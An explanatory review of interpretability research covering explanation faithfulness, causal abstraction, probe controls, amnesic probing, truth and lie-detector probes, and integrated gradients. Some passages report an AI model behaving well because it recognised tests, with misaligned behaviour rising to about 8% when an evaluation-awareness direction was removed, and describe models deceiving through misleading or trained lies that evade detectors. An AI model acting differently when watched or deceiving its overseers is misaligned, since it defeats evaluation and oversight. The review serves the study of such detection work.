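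Researchers who explain a model's individual decisions, for instance by highlighting the words that mattered, usually want the explanations to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which others had often confused with it. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations may produce very plausible accounts of a model's decisions, with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

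They conclude that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not use people's opinions of it, because anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, since an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. In their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation.

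Faithfulness is the right standard for the judge, but it is hard to test without a definition of "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions that existing tests rely on, but do not necessarily endorse them.

Under one proposed standard, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their predictions are the same. But one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time while another computes n(n + 1)/2. A good explanation should distinguish these programs, even though their answers always agree.

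Another proposed standard assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This standard can reject a correct readout, as the small network y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 0.5x₂ shows. At (0.51, 1), its output is 0.52 and its gradient map is (2, −0.5). At (0.49, 1), its output is 0.50 and its gradient map is (0, 0.5). The inputs and outputs are nearly the same but the maps are very different, so the gradient is unfaithful by this standard, even though it correctly reflects the ReLU switching off between the two points.

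The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It underlies erasure tests, in which researchers delete the words an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. But in the phrase "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other, so separate scores can't fully describe how the model uses them.

Because an explanation simplifies the computation, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They leave open how to measure faithfulness.

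### Agreement with a causal model

The theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) gives a more exact meaning to the idea that a network reasons in a certain way. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of the proposed algorithm and pairs each variable in it with some part of the network. The algorithm is a correct description if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the part of the network paired with it.

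Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then S + z, and that a certain group of neurons holds S. To test this with an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but gives those neurons the values they take for a source input, (4, 5, 7). If the hypothesis is right, S becomes 9 and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons actually hold y + z, it will output 1 + 12 = 13. Without the intervention, the output would be 6 under either hypothesis.

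Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions on which the causal model and the network give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the approach to the language model Alpaca, uses this proportion as a graded measure because a large network is unlikely to match the causal model exactly. Many existing experiments fit the framework. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that activation patching can serve as an interchange intervention. Marks and Tegmark's swap of Toronto for Chicago was the same kind of operation, though they used it to locate information, not to test a proposed algorithm.

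Causal abstraction is attractive mainly because it can distinguish algorithms with identical behaviour. But its results depend on which interventions people try, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify these. With (4, 5, 6) as the source input, both hypotheses about the adding network predict 12, so a test made up only of input pairs like this one would give the wrong hypothesis a perfect score.

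The result also depends on how variables are aligned with activations. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use optimisation to find a rotation of the activation space in which swaps along some of the axes have the predicted effects. The more freely they can choose the alignment, the less they can learn about the network from a match.

### Usefulness for a stated purpose

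One can also judge a readout by what people can do with it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which have measurable results on today's models. Success on these tasks should be evidence of progress towards a larger goal.

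The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It was unclear what a lower but still nonzero error meant. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

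Its main example of success comes from Anthropic. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

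Usefulness is a good standard when the purpose is clear and people can check the results. In this example, the intervention exposed behaviour that the tests had missed. It is harder to tell whether the model would misbehave 8% of the time if it didn't suspect a test, because the intervention could have had side effects. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty and also warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

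An imaginary case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system answers questions and displays a heat map of the words that supposedly mattered. The map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the system answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. A user who always accepts its answers gets 70 right. A user who distrusts maps full of punctuation will reject the 30 wrong answers, and if they answer 20 of those questions correctly without help, they will get 90 right.

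The map is useful but entirely unfaithful, because the highlighted words had no special role in the system's decisions. When the map highlights content words, users can reasonably conclude that the answer is probably right, but not that the system relied on those words. An experiment that measured only the users' scores would not show that the map is unfaithful.

### Standards for belief

Some concepts have their own requirements. A state that represents whether a noun is plural only has to track that property and affect the output in the right way, but beliefs should also cohere with one another. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Harding's criteria, which were designed for linguistic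 properties, include nothing equivalent to coherence or uniformity.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right about things the model should know. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, so they face the problem, acknowledged by Marks and Tegmark, that truth coincides with other properties in the data. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were accurate on statements without negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" were added.

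Coherence means that the readings obey logic and probability, at least roughly, and do not depend on wording. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Seven is larger than two" and 0.6 to "Seven is not larger than two", the readings add up to 1.5 instead of 1, and it is unclear what the model believes. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a probe can pass this test while tracking a property other than truth, such as whether most Westerners believe the statement.

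Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because people want to apply a probe to questions whose answers they don't know. They see some weak evidence against it in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction for truth can differ between statements about cities and their negations. A model without a uniform representation might still track truth piecemeal, but it wouldn't have a single representation of truth for a probe to find.

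Use means that the state affects the output as a belief should. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. But a belief's effect generally depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two would produce different outputs.

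### Realists and pragmatists

These standards leave unresolved a more general disagreement about whether a correct readout has to match something really in the network. Realists hold that a network has its own variables and that a good decomposition finds them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) identify this assumption in surveys of the field, one of which describes the goal as finding "ground truth network features". In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the related aim of fully understanding how networks work by finding simple and rigorously faithful circuits (groups of components that together perform a task). Gao argues that this makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A reader objects in a comment on the piece that AI systems inherit much of the world's detail and that no person could hold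 all of it in mind.

Pragmatists want readouts that support prediction and control. Williams and colleagues argue for this from feature splitting, in which an SAE finds many fine features or fewer coarse ones, depending on the experimenter's choices. They doubt that there is one right answer to the realist's question of which set is the network's own. Similarly, a biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both descriptions are correct. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A decomposition can still be wrong by this standard, for instance if interventions on its parts don't have the effects it implies.

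Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. They cite the poor performance of SAE probes on new kinds of data as a case where the evidence failed to do this. In their view, what people can know about a network is the structure that stays the same across all descriptions the evidence allows. These descriptions can use different variables, as Cartesian and polar coordinates do for the same points, and Joshi and colleagues don't claim that one set is the true one.

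In practice, the two sides accept much of the same evidence. Google DeepMind counts predictions about mechanisms as proxy tasks. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests, which researchers can check.

The disagreement matters most when nobody can check the result. If an auditor has a set of known lies, a lie detector's record on them may be enough to justify trusting it. A future model might deceive people without leaving any known lies to test against, and the auditor would then need another reason to expect the detector to work. Realists can offer one if the detector reads a variable that the network depends on when it lies. But a variable found in one model may be missing from the next, so realists too would need evidence that the finding carries over.

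## Does an accurate probe show what the network represents?

Suppose a probe trained to detect lies from a network's activations gets 97% of its test cases right. This shows that lying can be decoded from the activations, at least in cases like those tested. It doesn't follow that the network represents lying. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, taking little from the activations except which words were in the sentence. It may respond to something that merely accompanied the lies in the data, such as a style of prompt. Or it may read information in the activations that has no effect on what the network does. Researchers have developed checks for each possibility, and a probe can pass some and fail others.

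### Control tasks

As with Othello-GPT, a powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself from activations that merely preserve the input. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to photography. Training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures does not show that the camera has learned to recognise them.

A probe can be trained to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most English words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so the probe can do well by identifying the word from the activation and giving its usual label. In that case the probe learned those labels during its own training and didn't read them from the activation.

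To measure how much a probe can memorise in this way, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, replaced the real labels with random ones. They drew one label at random for each distinct word, keeping the overall frequency of each label about the same. If "ran" happens to draw "adjective", it counts as an adjective in every sentence. The network can't have learned these labels, because Hewitt and Liang made them up after its training. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising what goes with it. They defined

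selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 40,000 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real labels could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise.

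The gap was worse on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Here the control gave each distinct word a fixed random rule, such as "attach to the first word of the sentence". The hidden-layer probe was slightly more accurate on the random rules (93.0%) than on the real grammar (92.3%).

Larger probes also made characteristic mistakes. In part-of-speech tagging, the hidden-layer probe often labelled names like "Environmental Systems" as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it picked up signs of a name and signs of a plural separately and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do. The combination would then come from the probe rather than from ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not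 reliably help.

Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks better. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so words may be easier to identify from it. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the earlier comparison of a probe to a thermometer fits less well than a comparison to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

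### Simple probes or powerful ones

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should stop limiting the complexity of probes. They see probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property and the activations. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on this information, as in Harding's test for Information, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. They therefore call the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy, because a probe can't learn the task from activations that lack the information.

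The argument is valid, but it implies that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has by this measure exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the plain text does. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about the grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations can't contain less either. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded. People seem to want to know how easy the information is to extract, which Pimentel and colleagues say still needs a formal definition.

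They did find a use for comparisons. If T is the property, R the activation and c(R) a reduced version of the activation, the gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

When c(R) keeps only the identity of the word, the gain measures how much the surrounding sentence adds. In their estimates, BERT did better than the word alone on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. BERT did better on grammatical dependencies in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. Part-of-speech probes therefore succeed in large part because words are not very ambiguous.

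Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ), the cost is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ).

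A label takes one bit to send if the probe gives it probability 0.5, and almost no bits if the probe gives it 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next batch, train again on everything sent so far, and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern, even the early probes predict well, which keeps the total low. Random labels take many more bits because the probe has to learn them word by word.

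On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers got 97.5% of the real labels and 91.9% of the random ones right. Those accuracies look similar, but the real labels took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the layer below, where ELMo has not yet taken any context into account, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took more kilobits to send (302 against 173). Voita and Titov found that the number of kilobits was stable across probe sizes, so there was no need to search for the right limit on the probe's size.

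Other work questioned what selectivity measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that learned 74.48% of the random labels. That made it the least selective probe tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. Success on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71.2% of them from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from its second. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent as controls.

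This dispute is now mostly history, but the controls have survived it. Barez and colleagues still cover control tasks and selectivity in their 2026 survey, and researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

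Researchers also still use larger probes to check linear ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares both on the same networks and finds similar results, for example 0.961 for a linear probe and 0.969 for one with a hidden layer. The conclusions are therefore unlikely to depend on using a linear probe.

### Removing the information

A probe can pass all these controls and still read something that the network doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) with a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and does very well. The forecasts contain only information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them. Similarly, a probe is trained to give accurate probabilities, regardless of whether or how the network uses the same information.

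Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting a property from BERT's activations and checking whether it got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property and then projected the activations so that the probe could no longer distinguish them:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

For the small example probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.4, the activations (1.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 1) gave readings of 0.90 and 0.27. The projection moves them to (0.46, 0.92) and (0.44, 0.88), which makes w·h′ zero and the reading 0.40 for both. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained one on the projected activations, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

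Deleting so many directions could harm the model whatever those directions contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. In the tests on activations from BERT's last layer, with the words to be predicted visible in the input, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Words predicted after removing the property | Words predicted after removing random directions |
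|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing would, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property worsened BERT's predictions.

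Six properties are too few to establish whether there is a correlation. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier and no longer use them in the last layer. Their method also removes only what linear probes can find, so the model might still use phrase information that remains in another format. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, which is still very little for something so easy to decode.

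The removal method was crude. To delete grammatical dependencies, it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that, for two of the properties, random deletions now did more harm than targeted ones. Those results don't show that BERT used either property.

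They then tried a gentler method that removes one direction per label, based on the average activation for that label. Deleting dependencies this way lowered word-prediction accuracy to 79.5%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 94.0%. For fine parts of speech, the figures were 65.4% and 93.9%. BERT seems to use both properties, but dependencies account for about 15 points of accuracy rather than 87, and they matter less than parts of speech, which reverses the original order. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. The flaw they found threatens that result less, because a method that removes too much should exaggerate a property's importance, and the original test showed no importance for phrase boundaries.

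### The probe's features and the model's

A truth probe may combine many features, only some of which affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tried to separate the features that do from those that don't in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to be deceptive and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. Their probe, a truth direction found with the method from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024), separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

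The researchers used an SAE with 16,384 features to decompose the model's layer 20 activations, then ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's direction. This measures how much the probe's reading changes as the feature gets stronger. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's strength. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but above chance.

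Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model gave valid answers throughout. The probe's reading, however, moved about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones.

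The difference was smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with shared features changing 12.2% of the answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%. The experiment also used only one model, one layer and one SAE.

The truth direction does affect the network's answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the entire direction, 18.1% of the answers changed, more than when they removed the 16 best-known shared features. The ranking by |w·dᵢ| failed because it ignores how strongly each feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. Removing 16 features chosen by a method that took strength into account changed 17.6% of the answers.

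In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes weren't a return to honesty. The removal seems to take away a bias towards answering "True", whether or not that is the right answer.

A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to what matters because they may depend on arbitrary training choices. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights. All the probes were at least 98% accurate on their training data, but the overlap between their top 30 features fell as low as 7%.

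### Negations, new topics and new formats

Researchers can check whether a probe tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it by testing the probe on statements where the two differ. Negated statements are the simplest case. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-30B using statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the probes classified only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts correctly. Adding the un-negated versions of these facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 60%.

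*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* lists properties that would have worked just as well as truth for the original probes, including "true and contains no negation", "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" and "true or asserted in textbooks". It compares this to an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and fails when a cow stands on sand.

Accuracy of 37% is odd, though, because a probe that found nothing useful in negated sentences should get about half of them right. Bürger and colleagues have an explanation. They found that truth occupies two dimensions in the activations. Along one direction, true statements are on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, the sides swap for negated statements. Say the activations are

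- (1, 2) for a true statement without "not" and (−1, −2) for a false one,
- (1, −2) for a true statement with "not" and (−1, 2) for a false one.

A probe trained only on statements without "not" will use the direction (1, 2), because both entries help separate true statements from false ones. It scores the true ones 5 and the false ones −5, so it classifies them all correctly. But it scores true negated statements −3 and false ones 3, so it gets all of those wrong. A probe trained on both kinds of statement will use the direction (1, 0), which classifies all of them correctly. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on this idea was about as accurate on more realistic lies (95%) as on simple statements.

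How much negation harms a probe's accuracy also depends on which layer the probe reads. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on statements like those in training. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0, meaning they ranked the statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, they generalised well to negated statements. Testing only ordinary statements would have given no reason to prefer layer 15 to layer 5. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the choice of model matters more than the kind of probe.

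Truth probes transfer well to new factual topics once their training data include negations. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a direction in Qwen3-32B to statements about cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. It then applied the direction unchanged in 15 models, where the AUROC on 200 other statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But at a threshold that misclassifies 1% of false statements as true, the direction typically recognises only half of the true ones.

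Probes transfer less reliably between kinds of truthfulness. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on those five types. Probes trained on another kind of lying usually ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier research in which probes transferred between tasks of the same type, such as recalling facts, but failed on other types. Those researchers concluded that language models encode several notions of truthfulness and no universal one.

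A probe that transfers well to new topics can still be misleading if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that learned to detect lies about geography from 12 facts and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper warns that the probe may have picked up on the surface structure of the answers. Changing the topic does not rule this out if lies and honest answers still differ in wording or length. Tiwari and colleagues cite Sahoo and colleagues (2026) as evidence that highly accurate probes can exploit the format of a task.

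Role-play is a harder test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tried eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes did badly, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If all the falsehoods come from conspiracy theorists and all the truths from ordinary assistants, a probe can succeed by detecting the character. The paper calls for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

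Truth may also be the wrong thing to look for when detecting deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag such statements. The lies that researchers can easily collect may also differ from the ones that worry them. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, Cooney found that detectors got better at catching prompted lies as models became more capable, but this improvement did little to predict how well the same detectors would work on models trained to lie.

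### Transfer and causal effect together

A truth probe can reasonably be defended if it transfers widely and also has a causal effect. If a direction found with cities and their negations also works for Spanish translations, it can't depend on geography or on the word "not". If moving the activations along that direction also changes the model's answers in the expected way, the information was not just computed by the probe. Marks and Tegmark found both transfer and a causal effect in LLaMA-2. The truth direction from Bürger and colleagues also meets both conditions, since it handles negation and Tiwari and colleagues changed the model's answers by removing it. The same direction has to pass both tests, because equally accurate probes can differ greatly in causal effect, as Marks and Tegmark's did.

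A probe can also fail to transfer even when the network has a general truth direction. In the two-dimensional example, the probe that got every negated statement wrong was trained on activations that contained such a direction, but it missed the direction because nothing in its training data distinguished it from the other one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar result on a larger scale. Probes for sycophantic lies failed on other datasets, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which shows that a general direction exists for those datasets. To test whether it extends further, researchers have to leave a whole type of lie out of the training data and see whether the probe catches it.

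The defence is weakest against rivals that would pass both tests. One such rival is "commonly believed", which applies to statements on every topic and would help a model predict human text. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better datasets can exclude every such rival, because researchers need statements with undisputed truth values to label, and most undisputed truths are commonly believed. Including common misconceptions helps somewhat, since experts know the right answer and most people don't. It helps less with questions that experts can't answer either, which are the ones where people would most like to have a truth probe.

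## What does an attribution map have to get right?

A probe can learn the wrong property from its training labels. Most attribution methods avoid this problem because they compute scores from the network with a formula, without training labels. But different formulas often give different scores for the same prediction. They don't all compute the same quantity, so whether a score is correct depends on which quantity it is supposed to measure.

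Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

This function equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 it is flat, so the gradient is 0. The paper's own method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline. With a baseline of 0, it gives x a score of 1, because the output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input.

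Both scores are correct. The gradient shows that raising x from 2 to 2.01 would not change the output. Integrated gradients show that the output is 1 higher than it would be if x were 0. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the two methods have different estimands. People make mistakes when they interpret one score as if it measured what the other does, for instance by concluding from the zero gradient that x made no difference, or from the score of 1 that a larger x would raise the output further.

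### Integrated gradients and their axioms

For a network with output F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i (here, one entry of the input, such as a pixel) is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and the formula multiplies that average by the distance feature i moves. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For real networks, software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points.

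Sundararajan and colleagues chose this formula by stating axioms that any attribution method should satisfy. They had found no experiment that could separate a badly behaved method from a badly behaved network or from the side effects of altering the input. Their main axioms are:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
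- Sensitivity (b): if the output doesn't depend on a feature at all, that feature gets a score of zero.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.

The gradient violates sensitivity (a) in the example above. Completeness guarantees sensitivity (a), because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. For the small network y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 0.5x₂ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give 2 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.5.

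According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), implementation invariance fails for DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two popular methods that pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer. But a map that satisfies this axiom can describe only the function a network computes, not the steps it takes to compute it. For example, a network that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time and a network that computed n(n + 1)/2 would have to get identical maps, although a faithful explanation would distinguish them.

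The axioms also allow more than one attribution. Paths other than the straight line satisfy all four, and so do averages over several paths. Shapley values, from cost-sharing economics, are one such average. They are computed by switching the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each feature's effect. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the line. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each feature, because the output rises only when the second feature is switched, whichever one that is. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

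*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every uniqueness proof for integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept such axioms as meaningful sanity checks but deny that they define a correct explanation. They also argue that methods satisfying these axioms can give importance to inputs that carry no information about what the network is predicting.

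### The choice of baseline

Attribution scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline in the one-input example is 0.5 instead of 0, x gets a score of 0.5, and if it is 1.5, x gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that stands for the word at the network's input). An output near zero is not enough by itself, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and a map that used this picture as its baseline would partly reflect the microscope.

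Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero even if the network recognises penguins by their black feathers. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) include a similar case in *XAI-Units*, a collection of tests for attribution methods. A heart rate of 0 matters a great deal to a model that predicts heart conditions, so they expect a good method to give it a nonzero score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it zero. That score is correct about the difference between this patient's heart rate and the baseline, but that comparison is not useful to a doctor.

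With a sensible baseline, the method can reveal real faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. This led them to a design flaw that made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. In a network that classified questions, they found that the name "Charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

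### Maps from networks with random weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (a saliency map is an attribution map for an image). They were concerned that people judge maps by eye. Some attribution methods produce maps that resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network.

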